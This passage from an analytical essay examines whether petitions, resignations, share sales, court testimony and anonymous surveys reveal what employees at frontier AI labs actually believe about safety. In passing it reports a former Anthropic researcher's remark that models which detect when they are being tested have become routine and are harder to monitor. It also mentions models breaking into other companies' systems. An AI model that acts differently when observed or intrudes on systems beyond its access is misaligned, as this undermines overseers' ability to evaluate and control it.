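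Comparing two statements at the same company avoids some of this trouble. At OpenAI, 93 people had signed the military statement after its first few days, and 350 signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. The company's endorsement probably increased the second number, but OpenAI had also hired many people between the two statements, and the Hugging Face break-in had just alarmed its staff.

At Google, by contrast, more employees signed the military statement (573) than "Pacing the Frontier" (199). Zvi doesn't mention Google endorsing the July statement, so its employees may have had less encouragement to sign than staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Military work may also matter to many Google employees who aren't involved in building AI models. Someone who saw only the July figures would think Google's staff were the least inclined to sign petitions, although they had provided most of the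 signatures in February.

### Conformity and reward

The first names on the "Pacing the Frontier" list are mostly chief scientists, founders and other executives. A junior Anthropic employee could see that the chief executive had signed and could expect the company to approve of others signing. An OpenAI employee who signed the earlier statement supporting SB 1047 could not expect such approval. A signature on the SB 1047 statement is therefore stronger evidence of conviction than one on "Pacing the Frontier", even though the latter had about ten times as many signers.

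But the pressure to conform can't have been nearly as strong at Anthropic in July 2026 as at OpenAI in November 2023, because about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by the end of the first day. Those who did sign were probably people who cared about the subject or whose close colleagues were signing, so they are more likely than OpenAI's signers to differ from the rest of the staff.

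Nearly a quarter of the signers hid their names, compared with four of the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. The employers' support probably explains part of the difference. It is less clear why anyone at Anthropic would hide their name on a statement the chief executive had signed. They may have worried about strangers online or future employers, or disliked publicity.

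Senior staff also signed at a higher rate. Zvi noticed that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people at the labs had signed, and thought the organisers had concentrated on them. This fits Samuel Marks's claim that senior employees are more worried, but the rate would also be higher if the organisers had asked senior people first. We can't tell which explanation is right without a record of whom they asked.

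### What the signers agreed to

Organisers can get a larger share of employees to sign a letter by weakening its demand. Suppose that in a lab of 1,000 employees, 50 want AI development to slow down now and another 250 want only the option to slow it down later. If everyone signs whatever they agree with, a letter demanding a slowdown gets 50 signatures and a letter asking for the option gets 300. Headlines will make the staff seem more worried in the second case, although their views are the same in both.

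"Pacing the Frontier" took the second approach. Its central claim is that society "may need the option to buy time". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of the signers, told her they did not want a pause.

Seventy signers left public comments on the day the list came out, and their views differed widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, but wanted careful planning in case someone tried it anyway. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell,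 a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Only 6 percent of the signers commented, and those with strong or unusual opinions were probably more likely to comment.

Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic in protest, and Jasmine Wang signed about two months before OpenAI fired her. A count of signatures groups Coxon with Amodei, although they clearly disagreed about how Anthropic was behaving.

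Zvi defended the wording as about the best available trade-off between how much the letter said and who would sign it. He thought a stronger letter would have lost important supporters. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thought it was still "softpedaling". He argued that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization above 90 percent, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would not begin by praising the commutes it could offer.

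Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected it was meant to make readers think of models breaking into other companies' systems, while letting signers privately mean the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought it was the right choice. It may well have been if the aim was to persuade the government, but the ambiguity makes each signature weaker evidence of what lab employees believe.

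The letter shows that many powerful people at rival companies were willing to support the same request, which would have been hard to establish from individual posts. One nonprofit leader told Nolan that the letter showed a "strong consensus" in the industry, but by Trask's count, only about 4 percent of employees at the three labs had signed, too few to establish a consensus among the staff.

### Why people did not sign

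Some employees may have declined to sign "Pacing the Frontier" because they thought it went too far or, like Soares, not far enough. Others may have been on holiday, disliked petitions, or felt that their company's endorsement already represented them. Many may not have heard of it in time. If the organisers' request had reached only 1,000 of Anthropic's employees on the first day, the 546 signers would have been more than half of those who saw it.

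Zvi remarked that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list. Its employees may have disagreed with the statement or feared how their managers would react, or the organisers may have had few contacts there.

Abstaining was more noticeable at OpenAI in 2023, when nearly everyone must have known about the letter. But the 23 employees who had not signed by Monday night may have included supporters of the board, people unwilling to make a threat they didn't intend to carry out, and people who were away. We can't assume that all 23 were critics of Altman, and they weren't the only critics, since Sutskever was among the 747 who signed.

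Altman was the best-known person who did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", according to an AFP story in The Standard. In an interview published the same day, he said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could catch up. His company had endorsed the statement and, by his account, helped write it.

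## When insiders speak: shares, lawsuits and books

Employees who speak alone, unlike those who sign a petition, choose when to speak, and their timing may show what had kept them quiet. If employees stay quiet because they hold unsold shares, criticism of a lab should be rare before its staff can sell and more common once their shares have vested or they have sold them. If they speak because something alarms them, criticism should follow incidents, contracts and launches, whether or not their shares have vested or been sold. But courts, newspapers and publishers decide when many accounts reach the public.

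### Share sales from 2024 to 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI's employees had been able to sell shares at least eight times in five years, for more than $9 billion in total, as Wilson reported in *AI liquidity* (2026) from figures in The Information. In one of these sales, in November 2024, SoftBank bought $1.5 billion of shares.

In the much larger sale of October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which was about a third of the total. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could sell, which excluded everyone who had joined since October 2023.

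OpenAI had authorised share sales of up to $10.3 billion, but shareholders sold only about two-thirds of that. The company saw the low take-up as a vote of confidence, according to a person briefed on internal discussions who is cited in Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). The cap and the two-year rule may also have kept the total down.

Anthropic has held fewer sales, the first in May 2025. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported plans for another. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that it was open to current and former staff with at least a year's service. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of shares, but employees sold less because they were waiting for the stock market listing, according to a Bloomberg story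 summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sources*.

The undersold tender shows only that Anthropic's staff expected the price to rise, not that they were content. An employee who thinks AI is dangerous may also expect it to be very profitable. Those who kept their shares did well, since the November listing valued the company at about four times as much. But keeping them also meant that many employees still had a lot to lose after the tender closed.

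The table sets these sales beside the main public accounts by insiders.

| Date | Share event | Insider accounts | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | – | Jan Leike; Right to Warn letter | OpenAI's exit contracts leak |
| November 2024 | OpenAI staff sell $1.5 billion | – | – |
| April 2025 | – | Court brief and open letter by former OpenAI staff | OpenAI plans to restructure |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's first buyback | Two books on OpenAI | – |
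| October 2025 | OpenAI staff sell $6.6 billion | – | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic prepares a tender | Mrinank Sharma; an OpenAI researcher | Pentagon presses labs on military use |
| June–July 2026 | Anthropic announces a confidential filing to list | René Mayrhofer and Alex Turner, both Google; Pacing the Frontier | Google's Pentagon deal (April); Hugging Face break-in |
| August 2026 | OpenAI staff sell about $7 billion | – | – |
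| September 2026 | – | Jacob Coxon | – |
| October 2026 | Anthropic files publicly to list | Three dismissed OpenAI researchers | OpenAI fires the three |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists | Three former Anthropic employees talk to Fortune | Protest outside Anthropic |

### Whether criticism follows the sales

OpenAI's share sales did not lead to an obvious burst of criticism. None of the critics in the table left OpenAI and spoke out in the three months after either the November 2024 sale or the much larger one in October 2025. The dismissed researchers spoke out roughly two months after the August 2026 sale, but OpenAI determined that timing by firing them.

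Money could still discourage former employees from speaking out after these sales. Sellers usually keep some of their shares, and those who reached the $30 million cap may have had many more to sell. As long as OpenAI keeps holding tenders and deciding who can take part, a former employee with shares left has a reason to avoid annoying it. The sales could make it easier to criticise the company but also give staff less reason to quit. The Associated Press story *Sam Altman on AI bubble*, which ran in Fortune, described the October 2025 sale as designed to retain employees (O'Brien, 2025).

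Google is a useful comparison because its shares trade publicly, so employees don't have to wait for a tender offer to sell them. Mayrhofer and Turner both criticised Google within about three months of its Pentagon deal and gave military work as their reason. The April 2025 letter and "Pacing the Frontier" also followed identifiable events.

But frontier labs release models, sign contracts and have security incidents so often that an outsider who looks for a trigger after reading a resignation letter will nearly always find one.

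Share sales are common too. Suppose we count an account as following a sale if it appears within three months of the sale. Eight sales in five years then cover 24 of the 60 months, provided they are at least three months apart, so an account with a random date has a 40 percent chance of following one. With five critics of OpenAI, chance alone would put at least four in those months about 9 percent of the time, so finding four there would be weaker evidence than it seems that they had waited for their money.

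Many employees' timing also depends on when their own shares vest, whether they have held them long enough to sell, and how much money they need before they feel safe, rather than on the company's dates. Outsiders rarely know any of these personal details.

Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, while the company was preparing its tender. Someone afraid of losing access to the sale would probably have waited until it closed. But former employees could take part, and Sharma had worked there since 2023, so he may have known that leaving would not exclude him. We can't tell from the date whether he ignored the money or had no need to worry about it.

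### Jacob Coxon's forfeited shares

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Mills that the company's shares begin to vest after six months, so he received none. If his grant vested over four years, two more months would have earned him an eighth of it. He would have reached six months in early November, less than two weeks before the listing. He could not have known the listing date, but Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had filed confidential paperwork to go public.

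An employee who cared mainly about money would have waited for their shares to vest before resigning. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". But anyone who has worked somewhere for years will have vested shares, whether or not they were waiting for them.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that half of Anthropic's staff had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If the company hired at a steady pace over that period, about a third of its staff, like Coxon, had no vested shares. If vested shares had no effect on who spoke out, and new employees were otherwise as likely as others to leave and criticise the company, about a third of its critics would come from this group.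 The expected proportion is probably lower, because new employees have had less time to become disillusioned. Coxon and Sharma are the two best-known people to have left Anthropic in protest in 2026. Only Coxon had no vested shares, but two people are too few to compare with this estimate.

Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving, and he would have lost just as many if he had left without saying anything. Once he had resigned, he had no shares that Anthropic could threaten to take away. He made a similar point to Mills, saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." His case shows that unvested shares do not always keep people in a job, but it is much weaker evidence about whether shares silence the people who still own them.

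His OpenAI shares are a better test of that. He still owned some in September 2026, and he publicly accused the company of acting irresponsibly even though it had a history of threatening to exclude people from tenders. So he spoke while he still had money at risk. But a large OpenAI holding would have made the Anthropic shares easier to give up, and the size of his holding is not public.

He may also have just sold some shares. OpenAI's $7 billion tender took place the month before he resigned and was open to former employees, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Completes $7B Share Buyback in Preparation for Potential IPO*. If he took part, being paid in August could explain why he spoke in September. The summer's break-ins could also explain the timing, since Coxon told Mills that they had made the danger evident.

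Coxon's explanation fits neither very neatly. He said his breaking point was that models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. Models that can detect when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work. This change was gradual, so a table can't list a date for it.

### After Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price its employees held an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each (Fore, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, 2026). The average is misleading because, by one estimate, up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which leaves about 2,500 with less (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, 2026).

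The lock-up releases these shares in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent on the first trading day, and another 35 percent becomes eligible after the company publishes its 2026 results, according to Fore. For someone with the average holding, that is about $4.4 million and then $15.4 million at the listing price. Other blocks of restricted shares are released on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which cites the prospectus. More follow after each earnings report over the next year.

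If owning shares keeps people quiet, criticism from former Anthropic employees should increase as these dates pass. A listing should weaken the company's hold on them more than a tender does, because the company can decide who sells in a tender, while former employees can sell unlocked shares to anyone on the stock exchange.

They could still lose money if their criticism lowered the share price. Stock options, which seemed to discourage whistleblowing at misreporting companies, can magnify such losses. Options would barely magnify them at Anthropic, where employees with options can buy shares at an average of $2.91, according to Cameron. If the share price fell by a fifth from $83, the average option would lose about 21 percent of its value.

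One critic's effect on the price would also be hard to notice. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the next day at $88.30 and had fallen below $83 by the following Tuesday. They lost another eight percent on Wednesday, when high inflation figures and new tariffs worried investors.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. Two weeks later, no one had published a count of departures, and a count that early would not have meant much because employees could so far sell only a tenth of their shares.

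The typical employee has a strong reason to stay. After nine months on a four-year schedule, less than a fifth of a grant has vested, and resigning forfeits the rest. Early employees have much more vested and can more easily afford to leave. Most of them came from the AI safety community, so if their wealth makes them more likely to leave, the company will lose many of its more worried employees even if none of them objects to anything it has done. The public might then hear more criticism from former staff while the remaining staff become less worried on average.

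Three former employees did talk to Fortune for an article published nine days after the listing. They and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The date is at most weak support for the money explanation, because articles about a company's character naturally appear when it goes public, and the interviews may have taken place weeks earlier.

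Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. He had been saying similar things since September, but a count of every public appearance would include this speech as criticism prompted by a share event. A fair test should count only the first time each person speaks publicly.

Insiders also praise their companies around the time of a stock listing. Hours before trading began, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave a speech at the Nasdaq that stressed the company's "safety-first" culture. She and her brother Dario, the chief executive, then sold about $280 million of shares each, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*. She may have meant every word, but outsiders who compare the timing of critics' statements with the critics' finances should do the same for people who praise the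 company.

### The court brief and open letter of April 2025

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file an *amicus brief* in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In such a brief, people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. Theirs accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them to the company. The lawsuit later produced sworn testimony.

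Less than two weeks later, nine former employees and more than 20 outside experts signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from restructuring in a way that would end its nonprofit's control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, names five people who took part in both: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry.

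Only 16 former employees had spoken out across the two stories, though a reader of both might have thought there were 21. Hilton and Kokotajlo had also signed the Right to Warn letter the year before. People who have already criticised a company publicly have less to lose by doing it again, and organisers know to contact them.

Shares had little to do with when these people spoke. The twelve could file because Musk had sued, and the letter's signers had a deadline. OpenAI needed California's approval to restructure, and it had to finish by the end of 2025 to receive the whole of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. Some of the signers may have been unhappy with OpenAI for years, so the letter's date is poor evidence of when they became unhappy.

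Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who filed the motion for the twelve, also signed the letter. Without a lawyer willing to do the work, some of the former employees might have said nothing that spring. A legal case also selects for people with relevant knowledge. Someone who had watched OpenAI rush a safety test but knew nothing about its promises as a nonprofit would have had little to add.

OpenAI replied that its new structure would resemble those of other labs such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group behind the letter answered that none of its former OpenAI signers worked there. Todor Markov, who had given a declaration in the Musk case that month, worked at Anthropic but had not signed the letter. Confusing the signers with the former employees involved in the Musk case made the signers look like employees of a competitor.

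### Books and late accounts

Two books about OpenAI came out in May 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, several times as many people as signed the brief and the letter. Both books describe Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 and the earlier departure of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI more than four years before the books came out.

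A book publishes all at once what its author collected over months or years, so publication dates can make steady dissent look like a sudden wave. OpenAI seemed to be facing a wave of dissent when the brief, the letter and the books all appeared within about six weeks. Suppose that six employees a year had a serious dispute with a lab from 2019 to 2024, and that all 36 described it to an author whose book appeared in 2025. A chart by publication date would show no disputes for six years and then 36 at once, while a chart by the date of each dispute would show a steady six a year.

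Outsiders can avoid this mistake by recording when the event happened, when the person described it, and when the public heard about it. Authors seldom date their interviews, especially those with anonymous sources. Anonymity also hides duplicate accounts. Goldman's list of names shows who signed both the brief and the letter, but if the same unnamed engineer talked to two authors, readers may think two people gave those accounts.

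Late accounts also depend on memory. In a study from the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, many people remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had since happened. Similarly, after the board fired Altman, an OpenAI employee who had felt slightly uneasy about him in 2021 might remember expecting trouble all along.

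Memories of motives are probably the least reliable. Nolan asked former employees in 2026 why Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI more than five years earlier. Several said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei contributed. Both explanations are plausible, but by then the two companies were bitter rivals, and people who had picked a side had good reason to remember the more flattering one.

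Delay matters less when an account relies on documents. The April 2025 letter drew on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its leaders' public statements from 2023, so the signers did not have to rely much on memory. Delay can even make an account more accurate, because people who have left a company can compare notes with former colleagues, and an author who talks to 90 of them can check one account of a meeting against another. But people who compare notes may also repeat one another's mistakes.

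Books also reach employees who would never post on X, though probably few who have nothing much to report.

### How many cases a test would need

Anthropic's lock-up is a good test of the money explanation, because the company set the schedule before anyone knew who would speak. Outsiders could write down their predictions now and count new critics after each date on the schedule.

They would still be unlikely to learn much. Two prominent critics left Anthropic in 2026, so if the lock-up had no effect, we might expect an average of 0.5 critics in three months. If selling shares tripled this rate, which would be a very large effect, the expected number would be 1.5, and there would still be a 22 percent chance of seeing none. The chance of seeing two or more would be 44 percent, compared with 9 percent if the sales had no effect. Seeing one critic in those three months would be unsurprising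 either way.

Adding more labs would help only a little, because their critics do not speak independently. One widely read resignation can encourage others, as Coxon's did, so four posts in a week may have a single cause. Money and events can also combine to prompt someone to speak. An employee might be alarmed by a break-in in July, sell shares in August and resign in September, but would have stayed quiet if either the break-in or the sale had not happened.

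Resignations are much more common than public criticism, so they would make a better test. A researcher could compare Anthropic employees who had been there for five months when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in with those who had been there for seven. The two groups had seen much the same things, but only the second had vested shares. If resignations were much rarer before six months and jumped just after, unvested shares were probably keeping people in their jobs. LinkedIn profiles might be accurate enough for a rough version of this comparison, though it would not show how many of those who left had wanted to say something publicly.

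## Testimony and surveys that reach people who did not volunteer

People who write resignation posts, sign petitions or give interviews have chosen to speak. Courts and surveys can also reach people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. Lawyers can use a *subpoena* to order someone to testify, and a witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits perjury. In a survey, researchers choose whom to ask, though people can still refuse to answer.

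### What insiders said in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its nonprofit roots to enrich themselves.

Ilya Sutskever's testimony differed from his earlier public statements. In November 2023 he said he regretted helping to fire Altman, and he signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. At the trial, he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AI.

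Lawyers had already questioned him under oath before the trial, in an October 2025 deposition. According to the partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for OpenAI's independent directors and thought the appropriate action was "termination". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

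Sutskever's apology and signature made him look like a supporter of Altman. His mutual nondisparagement agreement with OpenAI restricted what he could say in public, but such agreements do not normally stop people from testifying.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a more specific accusation in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

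Yet Murati had wanted Altman to stay. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*. One former employee said that many signers of the staff letter had felt the same way.

Two former directors also described problems with what the board was told. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. Tasha McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. She had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

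Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said the company had shifted its focus from research toward products. She left in 2024 after OpenAI decided to dissolve her team.

Altman rejected Musk's central claim and said that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The court did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, as DW reported. The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. His loss therefore does not show that the testimony about Altman was false, though even a win would not have confirmed all of it.

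### Lawyers also select

Lawyers call witnesses they expect to help their side. If each side calls five employees, about half the witnesses will criticise the company, whether 10 percent or 90 percent of its staff are unhappy. Neither side has much reason to call an engineer who thinks the company is fairly well run and has no strong opinion of its chief executive.

A trial has one advantage over a collection of resignation posts, because the other side can question each witness and draw out comparisons that critics seldom volunteer. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Musk's lawyers called Campbell, but when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she said she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

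Most of these witnesses had a personal interest in the case or a history with the people involved:

| Witness | Role at OpenAI | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Musk wanted the court to remove him |
| Greg Brockman | President | Musk wanted the court to remove him |
| Ilya Sutskever | Former chief scientist and director | Owned about $7 billion of OpenAI and had founded a rival |
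| Mira Murati | Former chief technology officer | Had co-founded a rival |
| Shivon Zilis | Former director | Worked for Musk's company Neuralink and had four children with him |
| Tasha McCauley | Former director | Had voted to fire Altman |
| Rosie Campbell | Former safety employee | Had left after losing her team |

Sutskever had conflicting interests. His OpenAI shares could have lost value if Musk had won, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to protect OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman more believable. But he also ran a competitor, and a harsh account of Altman helped justify his vote to fire him.

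Witnesses can also avoid questions. At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much his OpenAI shares were worth, and the public learned the figure only at the trial. Sutskever also often said he did not remember. That may well have been true, since the events were two years old, but it is very hard to prove that someone is lying about what they remember.

When several witnesses repeat one person's claim, readers can easily think that each has confirmed it. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about the safety board's review of a model called GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same episode that only she described from her own experience. He got the story and the screenshots from her and had not spoken to the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. When asked whether the model had gone through the review, he said he didn't know. David Schizer, an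 expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyers would prove it had happened.

Sutskever said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

He also knew little about what the staff thought. A Wall Street Journal article had said he expected employees to cheer when the board fired Altman. He denied this under oath, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Within three days, 97 percent of them had signed the letter against the board. If a cofounder could misjudge his colleagues' reaction so badly, outsiders should be cautious when any insider says what "most people" at a lab believe.

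### How randomised response works

An ordinary staff survey can reach everyone, but employees may lie if they think a manager could see their answers. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect them, called *randomised response*. In one common version, each person answers truthfully with a known probability and otherwise gives a fixed answer, such as "yes".

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them saw it skip a safety test it had promised to run. A survey asks all 1,000 employees whether they saw this. Before answering, each person privately tosses two coins. Those who get two heads say "yes" regardless of what they saw, and everyone else answers honestly.

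About 250 people get two heads and say "yes". Of the other 750, about 75 saw a skipped test and also say "yes", so the total is 325. The researchers know that the coins produced about 250 of these answers. They subtract them, which leaves 75 out of 750, or 10 percent. In general, if p is the probability of a truthful answer,

true share = (share who said yes − (1 − p)) ÷ p

Here that is (0.325 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.10.

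A manager who got hold of the answers would find that 325 people had said "yes". Only 100 of them would have seen a skipped test, and any of the 325 could say they answered "yes" because of how their coins landed.

This protection makes the results less precise, because the number of people who get two heads varies by chance. With 1,000 employees, the estimate would usually fall between about 7 and 13 percent. With 5,300 employees, the size of Anthropic, it would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the truth. But for a team of 20, it could easily be wrong by 20 points, so the method is not much use for judging a small team.

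It also fails if people don't follow the instructions. An employee who saw nothing wrong may not want to say "yes" just because of two coins. If 50 such people say "no" instead, the total falls from 325 to 275, and the estimate falls from 10 percent to about 3.

*Hard garbling* avoids this problem by having a computer make the random changes. Heath explains in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* that everyone is asked to answer truthfully, and the software then records a fixed share of the "no" answers as "yes". Respondents never have to give a false answer themselves, so the method doesn't depend on their following the coins. If the software changes a quarter of the "no" answers, the formula is the same as before.

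The idea is closely related to Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of intimidation, in which a regulator also inspects some places that nobody has reported, to protect the people who report.

### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested hard garbling at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). The company's senior managers wanted to improve its personnel policies and find out how common harassment was. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone in 2021 (J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*).

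The researchers asked each worker whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them. According to VoxDev, the researchers randomly assigned each worker to either direct questions or hard garbling. The two groups should therefore have suffered about the same amount of harassment, so a large difference in their answers would probably come from the method.

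The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, and excludes the complaints that the software added:

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Reported with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | About 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | About 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | About 14.4% |

If the garbled answers are accurate, about three-quarters of the workers who had been physically harassed hid it when asked directly, compared with about three in ten of those who had been threatened. Managers relying on direct questions would then have underestimated both problems and misjudged their relative frequency. Threats seemed almost seven times as common as physical harassment in the direct survey, but only about two and a half times as common with garbling.

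The garbled answers may not be entirely accurate, though. Garbling also makes it safer to accuse a supervisor falsely. Reports of each type of harassment rose by between four and five percentage points, even though the percentage increases differ widely. About one worker in 20 may have hidden each type, or something about the garbled survey, such as careless answers, may have added a few false complaints to every question. Fear or shame seems more likely to explain most of the increase, but the comparison alone does not prove it.

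In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues also tried two more familiar ways of making people comfortable. In some interviews they spent time building rapport, and in some they did not record the worker's team. Neither clearly increased reporting. A lab that simply promises its staff an anonymous survey may therefore get answers little franker than before.

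Leaving out the teams also meant that the researchers could no longer see how harassment was spread among them. According to an earlier draft by Boudreau and colleagues, where they did have this information, they found that the problem was not limited to a minority of managers and that victims were often isolated in their teams. A victim who waited for a teammate to complain first might therefore never have complained.

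### A survey of a whole lab

A similar survey at a frontier lab could estimate how many employees had seen a certain kind of misconduct or held a certain view. It would need a complete list of staff, including contractors and people who had left in the past year. A survey of only current employees would miss worried people who had left.

An outside organisation would have to run the survey and keep the individual answers from the lab. The software should change the answers before storing them, so that neither a leak nor a court order could reveal what anyone had originally said. Employees would also have to believe that it worked this way. Many people at an AI lab can read code, so the organisation could publish the program for them to check.

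A survey shows less about the whole staff when fewer people reply. If 80 percent of employees reply and 10 percent of them report a skipped test, the true share among all staff could be from 8 to 28 percent, even if everyone who replied was honest. With a 95 percent response rate, the range would be 9.5 to 14.5 percent. The large survey of US federal employees in 2010 had a response rate of about 58 percent, which leaves a far wider range. Researchers can narrow the range by paying people to reply or by following up with a random group of those who didn't.

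The outside organisation should also fix the questions before it sees any answers, and the lab should not be able to remove the awkward ones. The survey should ask separate, specific questions rather than whether people are "worried about AI". It should ask whether the employee thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, whether they saw the lab skip a promised safety test in the past year, and whether they wanted to criticise the lab publicly but decided not to. The last question would help outsiders estimate how much criticism they never hear. The lab would have to promise that answering would not breach anyone's confidentiality agreement.

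Finally, the lab would have to agree in advance to publish the results whatever they were. Otherwise it could withhold a bad result, and outsiders might never learn that the survey had taken place.

Garbling would not remove every reason to lie. It protects employees from retaliation by a manager, but they could still lose money if bad published results lowered the share price. Someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares might prefer a reassuring result. But one answer among 5,300 would hardly affect the total, so this is probably a weaker pressure than fear of losing a job.

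No frontier lab seems to have publicly agreed to a survey like this. The garment manufacturer's managers wanted the information for their own use, while a lab would be giving it to regulators, rivals and people who might sue. The first labs to agree would probably be those that expected good results, so their results might not apply to the others. A regulator or a group of large investors could reduce this problem by asking every lab to take part at the same time and publishing the names of those that refused.

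## How to correct an inference drawn from those who spoke

Until a lab publishes a survey of that kind, outsiders have to reason from the people who chose to speak. What they can conclude depends on the claim. One credible person with documents can be enough to show that something happened. The papers that former employees leaked in May 2024 showed that OpenAI had threatened people's vested shares in its exit letter, and it did not matter whether those employees were typical. One good account can also disprove a claim that something never happens.

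Claims about how common something is need much more evidence. A list of 500 worried employees shows that at least 500 are worried, but not what their colleagues think, unless the list includes nearly everyone.

A claim about some employees can easily become a claim about all of them. *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, after leaving Anthropic, told the BBC that people still working there were frightened too. He was well placed to know that some of his colleagues were frightened, and three of them had already backed him publicly. But he had worked there for only four months and had presumably heard most from people who chose to confide in him, so his impression of the whole staff also came from a self-selected sample.

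### Working backwards from seven critics

In the invented lab of 1,000 employees, 100 were seriously worried and seven of them criticised the lab publicly. An outsider sees only the seven critics, and would see the same number if 300 employees were worried and 2.33 percent of them spoke, rather than 7 percent of 100.

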